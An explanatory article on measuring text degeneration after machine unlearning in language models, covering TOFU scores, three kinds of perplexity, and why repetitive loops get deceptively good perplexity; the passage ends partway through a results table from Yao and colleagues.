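# Automatic fluency metrics for detecting text degeneration after unlearning in language models

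## What goes wrong in the text of an unlearned model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it no longer shows the influence of chosen data or knowledge. A person may want private details removed, an author may object to a book in the training data, or a developer may not want a model to help with weapons. Retraining the model without the unwanted data would remove its influence, but this costs too much for a large model, so researchers adjust the finished model instead. The adjustment often damages the model's writing. When a user asks about the removed topic, the model may repeat one word until it hits its length limit, string fragments together, or answer fluently with invented facts. Degeneration is the loss of well-formed, coherent text. Automatic fluency metrics are formulas and trained models that score text for this kind of damage, so that people don't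 have to read thousands of answers.

The *TOFU* benchmark illustrates much of the field's vocabulary. To build it, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. They then fine-tuned existing models (trained them further) on all 4,000 pairs. Because the authors are fictional, a model can only have learned about them from this data. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, which in *TOFU* is the pairs about 2, 10 or 20 of the fictional authors. The retain set is the data whose influence should stay. A retain model is a comparison model trained without the forget set. It serves as the standard of normal behaviour because it never learned the information to be forgotten. Outside experiments there usually isn't a retain model, because unlearning is meant to avoid the retraining needed to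 produce one.

### Pushing an answer down

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these next-token probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_i \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

A decoding method picks the model's next token at each step. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one, so the same prompt always gives the same answer.

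Three unlearning methods come up again and again in comparisons. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set: training makes $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ larger for each question and answer, and gradient ascent makes it smaller. GradDiff (gradient difference) does the same but adds ordinary training on the retain set, to hold the rest of the model in place. NPO comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, who multiply the gradient-ascent step by a weight,

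$$W = \frac{2\,\pi^{\beta}}{\pi^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

where $\pi$ is the answer's current probability, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the original model and $\beta$ controls how quickly the weight reacts. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes rarer than it used to be, so the push fades once it has done its work.

On forget prompts, which are questions or text openings about the knowledge to be removed, these objectives all penalise one response without rewarding a replacement. GradDiff does reward good text, but only on the retain set, which is about other people. In *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) attribute the nonsense that NPO models produce to the lack of a replacement answer.

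Next-token probabilities must sum to one, so lowering one token's probability raises others. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that after the words "her father is a civil" a model gives "engineer" 0.90, "servant" 0.06 and everything else 0.04. If unlearning cuts "engineer" to 0.01, other tokens gain 0.89 in total, and the objective does not specify which ones. The result can be harmless text, useless text or the old fact in new words. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, asked an NPO model which language one of the fictitious authors writes in. The answer was "She mainly writes in English", the fact that the unlearning had targeted.

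*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses a single step of gradient ascent and finds that the most probable output other than the suppressed one is guaranteed to gain probability. This concentration gets worse when the suppressed output is already unlikely. The danger therefore lies in continuing to suppress an answer that the model has almost stopped producing, as plain gradient ascent does. Zhang and colleagues prove for a simple classifier that the model's distance from its starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

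In real models they observed "catastrophic collapse". Performance on other tasks quickly falls to zero, forgetting improves briefly and then deteriorates too, and the model eventually produces gibberish. Maini and colleagues saw gibberish after as few as two passes over the forget set, even with methods that also trained on retain data. Yao, Xu and Liu had already argued in *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023), one of the earliest papers on the subject, that nonsense is the expected result, because a model that learns only from bad examples has no information about what a good answer looks like.

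### Five example outputs

The table below gives five outputs that cover the main cases. Three are real sample outputs from Mekala and colleagues' paper, for models unlearned on TOFU, and the other two are constructed. The fluent false answer comes from AltPO, the method the paper proposes. AltPO suppresses the true answer as NPO does, but also trains the model on plausible invented alternatives.

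| Name | What the question asks | Output | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word loop | Full name of an author born in Baghdad in 1934 | The full name of the, is Jad Ambro Liter Liter Liter Liter Liter Liter | Real (GradDiff) |
| Sentence loop | Profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father | Her father is a teacher. Her father is a teacher. | Constructed |
| Word salad | Profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father | bHs she San's his el friend/li/g the link' link's | Real (NPO) |
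| Fluent false answer | Occupations of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents | Her father was a well-known actor, and her mother was a military officer. | Real (AltPO), shortened by one word |
| Short refusal | Profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father | I don't have the answer to that question. | Constructed |

In the original data, the Baghdad author is Jad Ambrose Al-Shamary, and Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a civil engineer and her mother is unemployed. The output with the word loop is broken, but it also leaks part of the answer, because most of the author's first two names appears before the repetition starts. The refusal's wording comes from a list of about a hundred such replies that Maini and colleagues used to train models to decline.

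Loops like the first one are common. A gradient-ascent model that Li and colleagues tested answered a question about an author's parents with the word "always", repeated hundreds of times. One of Maini and colleagues' models, asked what was next in an author's career, began a sentence about a successful series and then kept repeating "running". Some outputs in Yao and colleagues' experiments were only whitespace.

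Newer methods still have this problem. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, report that methods that only suppress knowledge still produce gibberish or harmful fabrications on forget prompts, because nothing controls the output. They also show a real output similar to the sentence loop. A model trained to reply "No idea" began with "No", continued with "No doubt's lead singer, Gwen Stefani", and then started the phrase again.

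The damage can also spread beyond the forget prompts. Peleg and colleagues used unlearning to target a model's knowledge of the Challenger disaster, then asked it which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger". With one method, the model just repeated the word "Answer".

### Why the usual scores can miss it

The two headline scores of the unlearning benchmark TOFU, forget quality and model utility, can both fail to detect a model that outputs "Liter Liter Liter".

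Forget quality starts from a quantity called the Truth Ratio. For each forget question, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct answer and five altered answers $\hat a$ that keep the sentence pattern but change the fact, for instance swapping historical fiction for romance as an author's genre. The Truth Ratio compares the probabilities that the model gives to these prewritten sentences:

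$$R = \frac{\text{average of } s(\hat a) \text{ over the five wrong answers}}{s(\tilde a)}, \qquad s(a) = \sqrt[n]{P(a \mid q)}$$

Here $q$ is the question and $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer $a$. Taking the $n$th root corrects for length. If the corrected probabilities average 0.2 for the wrong answers and the correct paraphrase gets 0.5, then $R$ is 0.4 and the model still assigns a higher probability to the correct paraphrase. When $R$ is 1, the two values are equal.

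Maini and colleagues compute this ratio for every forget question, once with the unlearned model and once with the retain model, and compare the two sets of values with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. Forget quality is the test's p-value. A high value means that the test does not detect a difference between the two models, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. With 400 forget questions, a model passes if the gap is below roughly 0.096.

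The unlearned model generates no text during this calculation. Mekala and colleagues object that the score depends on the probabilities of fixed sentences and does not measure what the model would write.

Maini and colleagues note that a model that produces gibberish may give similarly tiny probabilities to right and wrong answers, match the retain model's Truth Ratios, and so earn a high forget quality. However, they expected a model with random weights to pass the test on the forget set, and it failed every time, with p-values between about 0.0005 and 10⁻¹⁹. Forget quality therefore detects some ruined models, but it does so because their probabilities look odd, and a model can write nonsense while its probabilities for the prewritten sentences look ordinary.

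For the cases that go undetected, Maini and colleagues rely on model utility, which is the harmonic mean of nine scores. They measure the probability of the correct answer, a version of the Truth Ratio, and ROUGE-L recall, which is the share of a reference answer that reappears in the model's output in the same order. They take each measurement on the retain set, on questions about real authors, and on general facts about the world. They use the harmonic mean because a single very low score reduces it sharply. With eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.71 and the harmonic mean is 0.08.

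Model utility is a reasonable way to detect a model that has broken down everywhere, but it misses one that breaks down only when asked about the forgotten authors, because none of its nine numbers comes from the forget set. The word salad and the word loop in the table come from methods that cause this narrower breakdown. On the task of forgetting 10% of the authors, NPO reached a forget quality of 0.68, and both NPO and GradDiff had a model utility of 0.64, compared with 0.62 before unlearning.

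Scores based on the text generated for forget prompts can be even worse if they measure only its distance from the old answer. Li and colleagues scored the "always" output on probability, ROUGE-L and a rescaled Truth Ratio, where lower values mean more thorough removal. It got a perfect score of 0.00 on all three.

Both TOFU scores are still in use. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) defines them essentially as Maini and colleagues did. *TULIP* (2026) keeps forget quality but simplifies model utility to an average of ROUGE-L recall over the same three groups of questions, so model utility still excludes the forget prompts.

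Mekala and colleagues give two reasons why it matters if a model produces nonsense about a topic it was supposed to forget. First, a model with no training data about a person can normally still give a sensible reply to a question about them, so a model that loses this ability is less useful. Second, nonsense on one narrow topic is conspicuous and can show an outsider what the developer tried to remove, which defeats the purpose if the goal was privacy.

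### What "fluency" covers

Measuring the damage means deciding what counts as damage, and here the word "fluency" causes trouble. At least four properties are in play:

- Fluency, in the narrow sense, is well-formed text: real words in grammatical sentences.
- Coherence is whether the sentences fit together into a connected whole.
- Relevance is whether the text responds to the question.
- Truth is whether its claims are correct.

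The five outputs come apart along these lines.

| Output | Fluent | Coherent | Relevant | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word loop | No | No | At first | In part, since some of the name survives |
| Sentence loop | Yes, sentence by sentence | No | Yes | No |
| Word salad | No | No | No | Nothing to check |
| Fluent false answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Short refusal | Yes | Yes | Arguably | No claim about the author |

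A few of these entries are judgement calls. Refusal is the hardest to classify, because researchers disagree about whether an unlearned model should decline to answer or invent something, as a retain model might. A fluent answer can also miss the question entirely. Mekala and colleagues made up an example in which someone asks how the professions of a woman's sisters affected her volleyball, and the answer is that she was "very inclined to dance".

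Papers separate these properties differently. Zhang and colleagues use "fluent" roughly in the narrow sense, for output with sound linguistic structure but incorrect content. Li and colleagues prefer "naturalness", which requires text to be fluent and logical regardless of its content, so it also covers some coherence. Mekala and colleagues combine coherence and consistency with the question into a single pass-or-fail score called forget utility.

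Papers can use the word "fluency" for different measurements. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared software framework for testing unlearning methods, includes a score called forget fluency, which is the output of a small classifier trained to recognise gibberish. Yao and colleagues measure fluency as the perplexity of the generated text under a second language model, meaning how improbable the text is under that model. A higher number is better on the classifier's scale but worse on the perplexity scale.

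## Three different measurements called perplexity

Unlearning papers use "perplexity" for three measurements that differ in which text is scored and which model scores it. Only one of the three uses a separate model to score text that the unlearned model wrote.

The basic formula is the same in every case. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a documentation page from a company that distributes open models, defines perplexity as the exponential of the average negative log probability per token:

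$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid y_{<i})\right)$$

Suppose that after the word "Her" a model gives the four tokens of "father is a teacher" the invented probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.0625. The negative natural logs are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 2.77. Their average is 1.39, and $e^{1.39}$ is 4. A perplexity of 4 means that the model did as well as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens at each step. If a word with probability 0.0001 replaces "teacher", the perplexity rises to 20, so a single surprising token can dominate the result in a short text.

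The lowest possible perplexity is 1, for a model that gives every token in the text a probability of 1. A model that spreads probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a perplexity of 50,000. A model can score worse than that, with no upper limit, because the probabilities it gives the tokens in the text can be arbitrarily close to 0. Some papers report log perplexity, which is the average negative log probability per token, before exponentiation.

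| Measurement | Text | Scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus perplexity | A fixed text that people wrote | The unlearned model |
| Self-perplexity | The unlearned model's output | The unlearned model |
| Reference-model perplexity | The unlearned model's output | A second, unmodified model |

A standard identity shows why these behave so differently. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, use it to compare perplexity on human text with perplexity on generated text. If text comes from a source $T$ and a model $S$ scores it, the expected negative log probability splits into two parts:

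$$H_{\times}(T, S) = H(T) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T \,\|\, S)$$

$H(T)$ is the entropy of the source, which is low when the source produces nearly the same text every time. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the scorer's predictions match the source exactly and grows as the match gets worse.

With corpus perplexity, the source is fixed, so only the divergence between the source and the scorer can change. With reference-model perplexity, both the divergence and the source's entropy can change, so a drop may mean either that the text is closer to the reference model's distribution or that it has become less varied. With self-perplexity, the source and the scorer are the same model, so the divergence is zero and only the entropy is left.

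### Corpus perplexity

In *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) removed large numbers of facts from two older models, GPT2-XL and the larger GPT-J-6B. For what they call a fluency analysis, they computed each model's log perplexity on 1,000 samples of educational web text. The original GPT2-XL scored 2.66, which is an ordinary perplexity of about 14. They applied SeUL, a method that reverses training on selected spans of text, to three sets of facts. GPT2-XL's score rose to 2.69 after the smallest set, 10.82 after the middle one, and 96.95 after the largest, which came from Wikipedia. GPT-J-6B went from 2.31 to 121.94 on the Wikipedia facts. The paper's own method, LaW, left GPT2-XL at 2.75 and GPT-J-6B at 2.42.

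These values are more extreme than they look on a log scale. A model that gave all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would have a log perplexity of 10.82, and the middle set was enough to raise GPT2-XL's to about that level. The model still kept some of its reasoning ability, averaging 0.36 on three reasoning tasks, down from 0.51. At a log perplexity of 96.95, which is a perplexity of around $10^{42}$, the reasoning average fell to 0.16, which is about chance.

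Wang and colleagues mark models with excessive perplexity as destroyed and leave them out of the comparison. SeUL's accuracy on the Wikipedia facts was 0.0000, which would otherwise be a perfect forgetting score.

Corpus perplexity measures how well a model predicts human-written text, but some papers present it as a measure of how the model writes. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025), for example, uses perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to assess "text fluency and diversity". The unlearned model generates no text in this test. At each position, it receives the human-written words so far and assigns a probability to the next one. Even if its prediction is terrible, the test continues from the human's word, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. None of the five example outputs would enter the calculation. A model that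 writes "Liter Liter Liter" only when someone asks about an author it was trained to forget can have a normal score on WikiText.

The choice of corpus therefore matters a great deal. *TRIAGE*, a framework by Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, uses three: text about the knowledge to be removed, text from the same field that the model should keep, and WikiText. For each corpus $C$ it divides the unlearned model's perplexity by the original model's:

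$$\text{PPL-ratio}(C) = \frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{unlearned}}(C)}{\text{PPL}_{\text{original}}(C)}$$

A ratio of 1 means no change. Both models use the same tokenizer, so the ratio also cancels some of the differences that make raw perplexities hard to compare. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B and WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. RMU and RSV are both methods that act on the model's internal representations. RMU pushes activations towards random vectors when the model processes dangerous text.

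| Method | Forget text | Same field, to be kept | WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSV | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| RMU | $10^{4}$ | $10^{2}$ | 1.0 |
| NPO | $10^{31}$ | $10^{30}$ | 1.1 |
| Gradient ascent | $10^{72}$ | $10^{70}$ | $10^{3}$ |

The middle column shows that RMU and NPO both seriously damaged neighbouring knowledge, even though they look harmless on WikiText alone. RSV has a perfect row, but its accuracy on the hazardous questions barely changed, which means it had unlearned almost nothing.

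Ataee and Triantafillou call the ratio a fluency check, but on the forget text they consider an increase compatible with successful unlearning. This makes sense because forgetting that someone's father is a civil engineer means giving the true sentence a lower probability. If the probability of "engineer" falls from 0.90 to 0.01 and nothing else changes, the perplexity of a ten-token answer rises by a factor of about 1.6. A retain model would also give the true sentence a higher perplexity.

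Missing facts can't explain a ratio of $10^{31}$, though. The ratio is the factor by which the probability of a typical token fell, and much of any document consists of words like "the" and "of", which a model can predict without knowing the subject. A ratio this large suggests that the model has broken down on the whole topic. Moderate ratios are harder to interpret, because a model that gives the true text a low probability may respond to a question with a refusal, an invented fact or incoherent text, and corpus perplexity doesn't show which.

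### Self-perplexity

Scoring the model's own output at least brings generated text into the measurement. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple to Forget*, define perplexity this way. The unlearned model answers a question $x$, and the same model then supplies the probability of each of the $n$ tokens in its answer $y$. Written with a product instead of logarithms, the perplexity is:

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right)^{-1/n}$$

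Self-perplexity measures how confident a model is in its own output. When Cong and colleagues asked a gradient-ascent model how an author had contributed to fiction, it answered "the the the", with a probability of 0.93 on a single token. If every token in a loop has probability 0.93, the self-perplexity is 1/0.93, or 1.08, which is close to the minimum of 1. The score is this good because the damage that causes the model to produce the loop also causes it to assign the loop a high probability.

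A good answer can score worse for the same reason. Suppose a model has properly forgotten what someone's father did for a living and now chooses evenly among twenty plausible jobs. Whichever job it picks has a probability of 0.05, and that token raises the perplexity even though the model's uncertainty is appropriate.

The results on TOFU's forget questions fit this account. Gradient ascent had a perplexity of 2.84, far below the original model's 17.00, yet GPT-4o rated its fluency at 1.03 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 4.88 for the original. On a second dataset, KnowUnDo, its perplexity was 1.60 and its fluency rating was 1.15. Ranking the methods by perplexity alone would put the most damaged model first on both datasets.

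But some of the published numbers don't seem to match the published formula. The original model reproduces the reference answers almost word for word, which would be very hard if it typically gave its own tokens a probability of one in 17. The mismatch looks larger for the NPO model, which has a perplexity of at least ten million on the forget questions. The base model, Llama-2, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the most probable next token always has a probability of at least 1/32,000. Cong and colleagues sampled only from the five most probable tokens and favoured the likelier ones, so the self-perplexity of the resulting text can't plausibly be in the millions.

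Cong and colleagues call the NPO values numerically unstable. The values might instead come from scoring with a different model, or with the same model but without the question. The argument about confidence doesn't depend on these figures, but they show that readers can't always tell which measurement a column headed "PPL" contains.

### Reference-model perplexity

Researchers can score an unlearned model's text independently by computing its perplexity under a second model that hasn't gone through unlearning. Yao and colleagues scored their outputs this way in 2023. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues call this measurement reverse perplexity in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024), and chose it because a model's score for its own text may be biased. They gave each unlearned model questions from WMDP, let it write up to 500 tokens, and computed the perplexity of its text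 under Llama-3.1-8B.

The unlearning method ELM trains a model to respond to dangerous topics more like a novice and less like an expert. Its three training terms erase the knowledge, retain other knowledge, and keep the text fluent. An ablation on the model Zephyr-7B removed these terms or replaced their targets with random ones. The paper also prints sample outputs for a question about two families of viruses. The table reports accuracy on the hazardous biology questions, where the original model gets 64.4% and guessing gets 25%.

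| Version of ELM | Reverse perplexity | Accuracy | Sample output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 11.0 | 29.7% | Readable but vague sentences that try to leave the topic |
| Random erasing target | 10.9 | 57.9% | Stray markup, then a garbled copy of the question |
| Random fluency text | 13.1 | 29.8% | A grammatical refusal to discuss abortion |
| Both random | 9.54 | 51.3% | "crefactor" over and over, with rising numbers |
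| No fluency term | 29.8 | 27.6% | Gibberish, by the paper's description |

The measure clearly detects the last case. It also separates full ELM from RMU on the same base model, at 10.9 and 24.8. But it does not detect a problem with the random erasing target, although Gandikota and colleagues say that randomising the target leads to incoherent outputs. The difference between 10.9 and 11.0 is not meaningful, since full ELM scores 10.9 in the paper's main comparison. The version that counts "crefactor" has the best score in the table because repetitive text is easy to predict.

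One printed sample can't represent a whole set of answers. The model with the random erasing target kept most of its biology knowledge, so many of its biology answers may have been normal and lowered the average perplexity. The score would then be less of an error, but no more useful for finding out whether the model sometimes breaks. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether an answer is relevant. The abortion refusal is well-formed English that has nothing to do with viruses, and its score of 13.1 is close to that of the full method.

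Lower values aren't always better. On Llama-3-8B the original model scores 9.1, while RMU scores 4.1, RepNoise (another unlearning method) 4.9 and ELM 4.5. Read as fluency, these scores would mean that all three methods improved the model's writing, but RMU also cut its general-knowledge accuracy from 62.1% to 40.1%. Gandikota and colleagues write that ELM is more fluent than RMU and RepNoise. The Zephyr results support this, but on Llama-3-8B-Instruct RMU scores lower than ELM, at 3.0 compared with 7.4.

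Human writing can have higher perplexity than model output. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) trained models to rewrite AI text in a human style. Scored with GPT-2, the human reference text had a perplexity of 23.69, and the output of one model, Mistral-7B, had 9.03. The paper interprets the low value as a sign that the text is too predictable, but notes that differences in register may contribute. A sensible target for an unlearned model is therefore the perplexity of normal answers to the same questions, from a retain model if there is one.

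Of the five example outputs, this measure should flag the word salad most reliably, since almost every fragment is improbable. The fluent false answer should pass, because "a well-known actor" is an ordinary phrase and the reference model is unlikely to have learned that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a civil engineer.

### Why values from different papers can't be compared

ELM's reverse perplexity on Zephyr is 10.9, and *Decouple to Forget* reports 9.51 for its own method on TOFU. The lower score doesn't show that the second method produces better text, because the two evaluations use different questions, different answer length limits (500 and 128 tokens) and, at least according to the definitions, different scoring models.

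Even among papers that use a reference model, the model varies. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) used a GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia text, and Gandikota and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B. A stronger model usually predicts ordinary prose better and so gives it a lower perplexity. A model trained on encyclopedia articles may give a chatty answer a high perplexity simply because of its style.

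Perplexity depends on the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, so two models can give a sentence the same total probability but have different perplexities. Suppose that probability is 1 in 4,096. If the first model splits the sentence into six tokens, its perplexity is 4, because $4^6 = 4096$. If the second splits it into four tokens, its perplexity is 8, because $8^4 = 4096$. Rare names like "Hsiao Yun-Hwa" make this worse, since tokenizers often break them into several pieces. Dividing the log probability by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this particular problem.

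For long texts, perplexity also depends on how much earlier text the scoring model receives. GPT-2 can process only 1,024 tokens at a time. Hugging Face tested the same GPT-2 model on the same WikiText data and got a perplexity of 19.44 with separate blocks of 1,024 tokens and 16.44 with blocks that overlapped by half. The overlap gave most tokens more context before them.

Short answers can also receive high perplexity because they contain little context. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) scored several text continuations with the model OLMo2-13B. A well-formed continuation received the highest perplexity, partly because it used "carrot" to describe a sound and partly because there was little surrounding text to offset the odd word. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) adds that punctuation can shift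 the score considerably. These effects matter for unlearning because methods produce answers of different lengths. A method that teaches short refusals may look less fluent than one that produces long, simple paragraphs.

Whether the scoring model receives the question can matter just as much. If an answer starts with "Her father", those two words might have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.1 without the question, but 0.5 and 0.8 after a question about her parents. If the probabilities of the other tokens stay the same, including the question lowers the perplexity of a ten-token answer by about 45%, but that of a hundred-token answer by only about 6%.

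Including the question also makes the score reflect relevance as well as grammar, because a reply about abortion is much less probable after a question about viruses than it is alone. But an answer that just copies the question becomes easy to predict. The formula in *Decouple to Forget* includes the question. Gandikota and colleagues describe scoring only the generated text, which may be why the off-topic refusal worsened ELM's score so little.

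## Why repetitive text gets a good perplexity score

Repetitive text is among the easiest to predict. After six copies of "Liter" in a row, a language model assigns a high probability to a seventh. Perplexity therefore falls as the repetition continues, and researchers interpret the lower score as better fluency.

The table applies the perplexity formula to three illustrative texts of 100 tokens each. A token's loss is its negative log probability in nats, so a token with probability 0.98 has a loss of 0.02.

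| Text | Cost of the tokens | Average cost | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word loop | 13 nats for the first three together, then 0.02 each | 0.149 | 1.16 |
| Normal sentence | 2.5 nats each | 2.5 | 12 |
| Word salad | 9 nats each | 9 | 8,100 |

Each of the loop's first three tokens has a loss of more than four nats, which is worse than normal prose, but the average spreads their total of 13 nats over the whole text. The same loop would have a perplexity of 3.7 if it stopped after ten tokens and 1.05 if it stopped after 500. A model that loops until it hits its length limit therefore gets a better score when the limit is higher.

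Repetition lowers the perplexity of the sentence loop in the same way. With a loss of 2.5 nats per token, "Her father is a teacher." has a perplexity of 12. If a second copy has a loss of 0.5 nats per token, the two copies together have a perplexity of 4.5.

### How a loop becomes predictable

Copying is usually a good way to predict text. A document that mentions "Hsiao Yun-Hwa" once will probably use the name again, and after the second "Hsiao" the best guess is "Yun". Language models develop circuits for this, called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. When text repeats in a loop, this guess is always right, and each new copy adds evidence for the same continuation.

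Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the effect on a model with 750 million parameters. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeated each one 100 times, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. The average probability rose with further copies, then levelled off. Even the random strings became more predictable, although the probability of ordinary sentences, which started out higher, rose faster. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had already seen this effect in the vast majority of phrases they tried, such as "I don't know."

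Xu and colleagues fed the model sentences it hadn't written and measured the probabilities it assigned to them. A reference model scores another model's output in the same way. Using a second, unmodified model therefore doesn't stop loops from getting a good perplexity score, because the repeated text in its context leads it to predict more repetition.

Newer models behave the same way. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, including a version of Llama-3.1-8B, which Gandikota and colleagues used as their reference model. They repeated sentences and short structured texts up to 200 times. A text counts as locked when each of its tokens has a probability of at least 0.9, because a common sampling method then can't choose any other token. Between 71% and 100% of the texts stayed locked through the last ten copies.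 A token with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 nats, so the perplexity of a locked stretch can't exceed 1.11. After 200 copies, the median probability of the next token in the loop was above 0.998 in ten of the eleven models. The 0.02 nats in the example above is therefore, if anything, too high for a long loop.

Models predict the first few copies of a loop less confidently than later ones. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, had small models continue the openings of 16,000 human-written sentences by greedy decoding, and 82% of the continuations became repetitive. They then showed the same models two copies of each repeated passage without the natural text that had preceded it. The models continued the same loop, but their confidence started much lower and took a few more copies to reach its earlier level. Different attention heads were also involved. A reference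 model reading another model's loop is probably closer to this second situation, so it may assign the start of the loop a higher perplexity than the model that wrote it did. The effect on the overall score is noticeable only for short outputs.

Researchers disagree about where the tendency comes from. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, attribute it to the training data. They found a strong correlation between repetition in the data and loops in the output, and they reduced the loops by limiting the model's attention to repeated words during training. Others attribute it to the copying circuits. According to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), nobody had compared the two accounts on a broad set of independently trained models. Xu and colleagues found that back-to-back copies of a sentence make up only about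 0.02% of the Wikipedia text their model learned from, which makes it harder to explain the loops as simple imitation. The dispute makes little difference for perplexity, since the next copy gets a high probability on either account.

### How people rate very probable text

Holtzman and colleagues tested whether the most probable text is also the best, as it would be if low perplexity meant good writing. They used GPT-2 Large to generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several decoding methods, and counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with at least three copies of the same phrase.

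| Source of the text | Perplexity | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, which looks for the most probable passage overall | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Nucleus sampling, which leaves out improbable tokens | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |

GPT-2 Large scored its own passages, so all the perplexities except the one for human text are self-perplexities. The two methods with by far the lowest perplexity loop most often. Sampling from all tokens almost never loops, but the text is incoherent and its perplexity is well above the human value. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that good text should have a perplexity close to that of human text, and that a lower perplexity is a fault.

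Human ratings follow the same curve. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020), 146 crowdworkers rated 100 generated responses of widely varying probability. Ratings rose with log probability up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern the paper calls the likelihood trap. Its example continuations of a prompt about a company's phone menu include a nonsensical one with a log probability of −229, a reasonable one at −86, and one at −23 that repeats the prompt. If each is 30 tokens long, as in the paper's main experiment, their perplexities are about 2,100, 18 and 2.2. A hundred responses is a small sample, so the exact turning point is uncertain.

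Both of these studies compare different texts. A more direct test is to damage good text on purpose and measure how its score changes. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) did this in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, using GPT-2 Large to score 2,786 passages from Wikipedia. The original passages had an average perplexity of 411.99. When the last ten tokens of each passage were repeated twelve times, the average fell to 4.84, and perplexity didn't rise for any passage. These averages exaggerate the effect, because a few short passages had enormous perplexities to begin with and longer texts tend to have lower perplexity anyway, so the share of passages whose perplexity rose is more informative. Adding one extra copy of only the last token raised perplexity for 70% of passages, as it should if perplexity measures quality. With nine extra copies, perplexity rose for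 only 0.5%.

Repetitive text also seems to get good perplexity scores when researchers steer a model by altering its internal activations. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) steered models this way and scored their output with Llama-3.1-8B. It found that perplexity didn't correspond to coherence, suggested highly repetitive output as the reason, and gave the perplexity results little weight.

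### Yao and colleagues' evaluation

Yao and colleagues encountered the problem in 2023. They applied gradient ascent to OPT-1.3B, OPT-2.7B and Llama 2 7B in three separate tasks: removing harmful answers, a Harry Potter book, and false answers to misleading questions. For the first task, they tested each model on 200 harmful prompts used in the unlearning, 200 new harmful prompts and 200 normal prompts.

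Diversity is the share of unique tokens in the output. Fluency is the output's perplexity under the original model, before unlearning. Unlearned models often repeated a single character, and fluency is not meaningful for such text. The table therefore shows "NM", for "not meaningful", instead of a score when more than 80% of the generated text is one repeated character.

They tried two main versions of their method, plain gradient ascent and gradient ascent with "mismatch", which also trains the model to answer forget prompts with random answers to other questions. This produced 18 unlearned models across the three tasks, and 16 of them received an NM on the forget prompts. The two exceptions were both from the harmfulness task.

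| Model | Version | Harmful answers | Diversity | Fluency (lower is read as better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Original | 47% | 0.787 | 2.655 |
| OPT-1.3B | Gradient ascent | 1% | 0.118 | NM |
| OPT-1.3B | Gradient ascent with mismatch | 6% | 0.832 | 1.509 |
| OPT-1.3B | Gradient ascent with a fixed refusal | 1% | 0.864 | 1.418 |
| OPT-1.3B | Training on human preferences, no unlearning | 4% | 0.868 | 3.414 |
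| Llama 2 7B | Original | 54% | 0.355 | 0.799 |
| Llama 2 7B | Gradient ascent | 2% | 0.953 | 1.288 |

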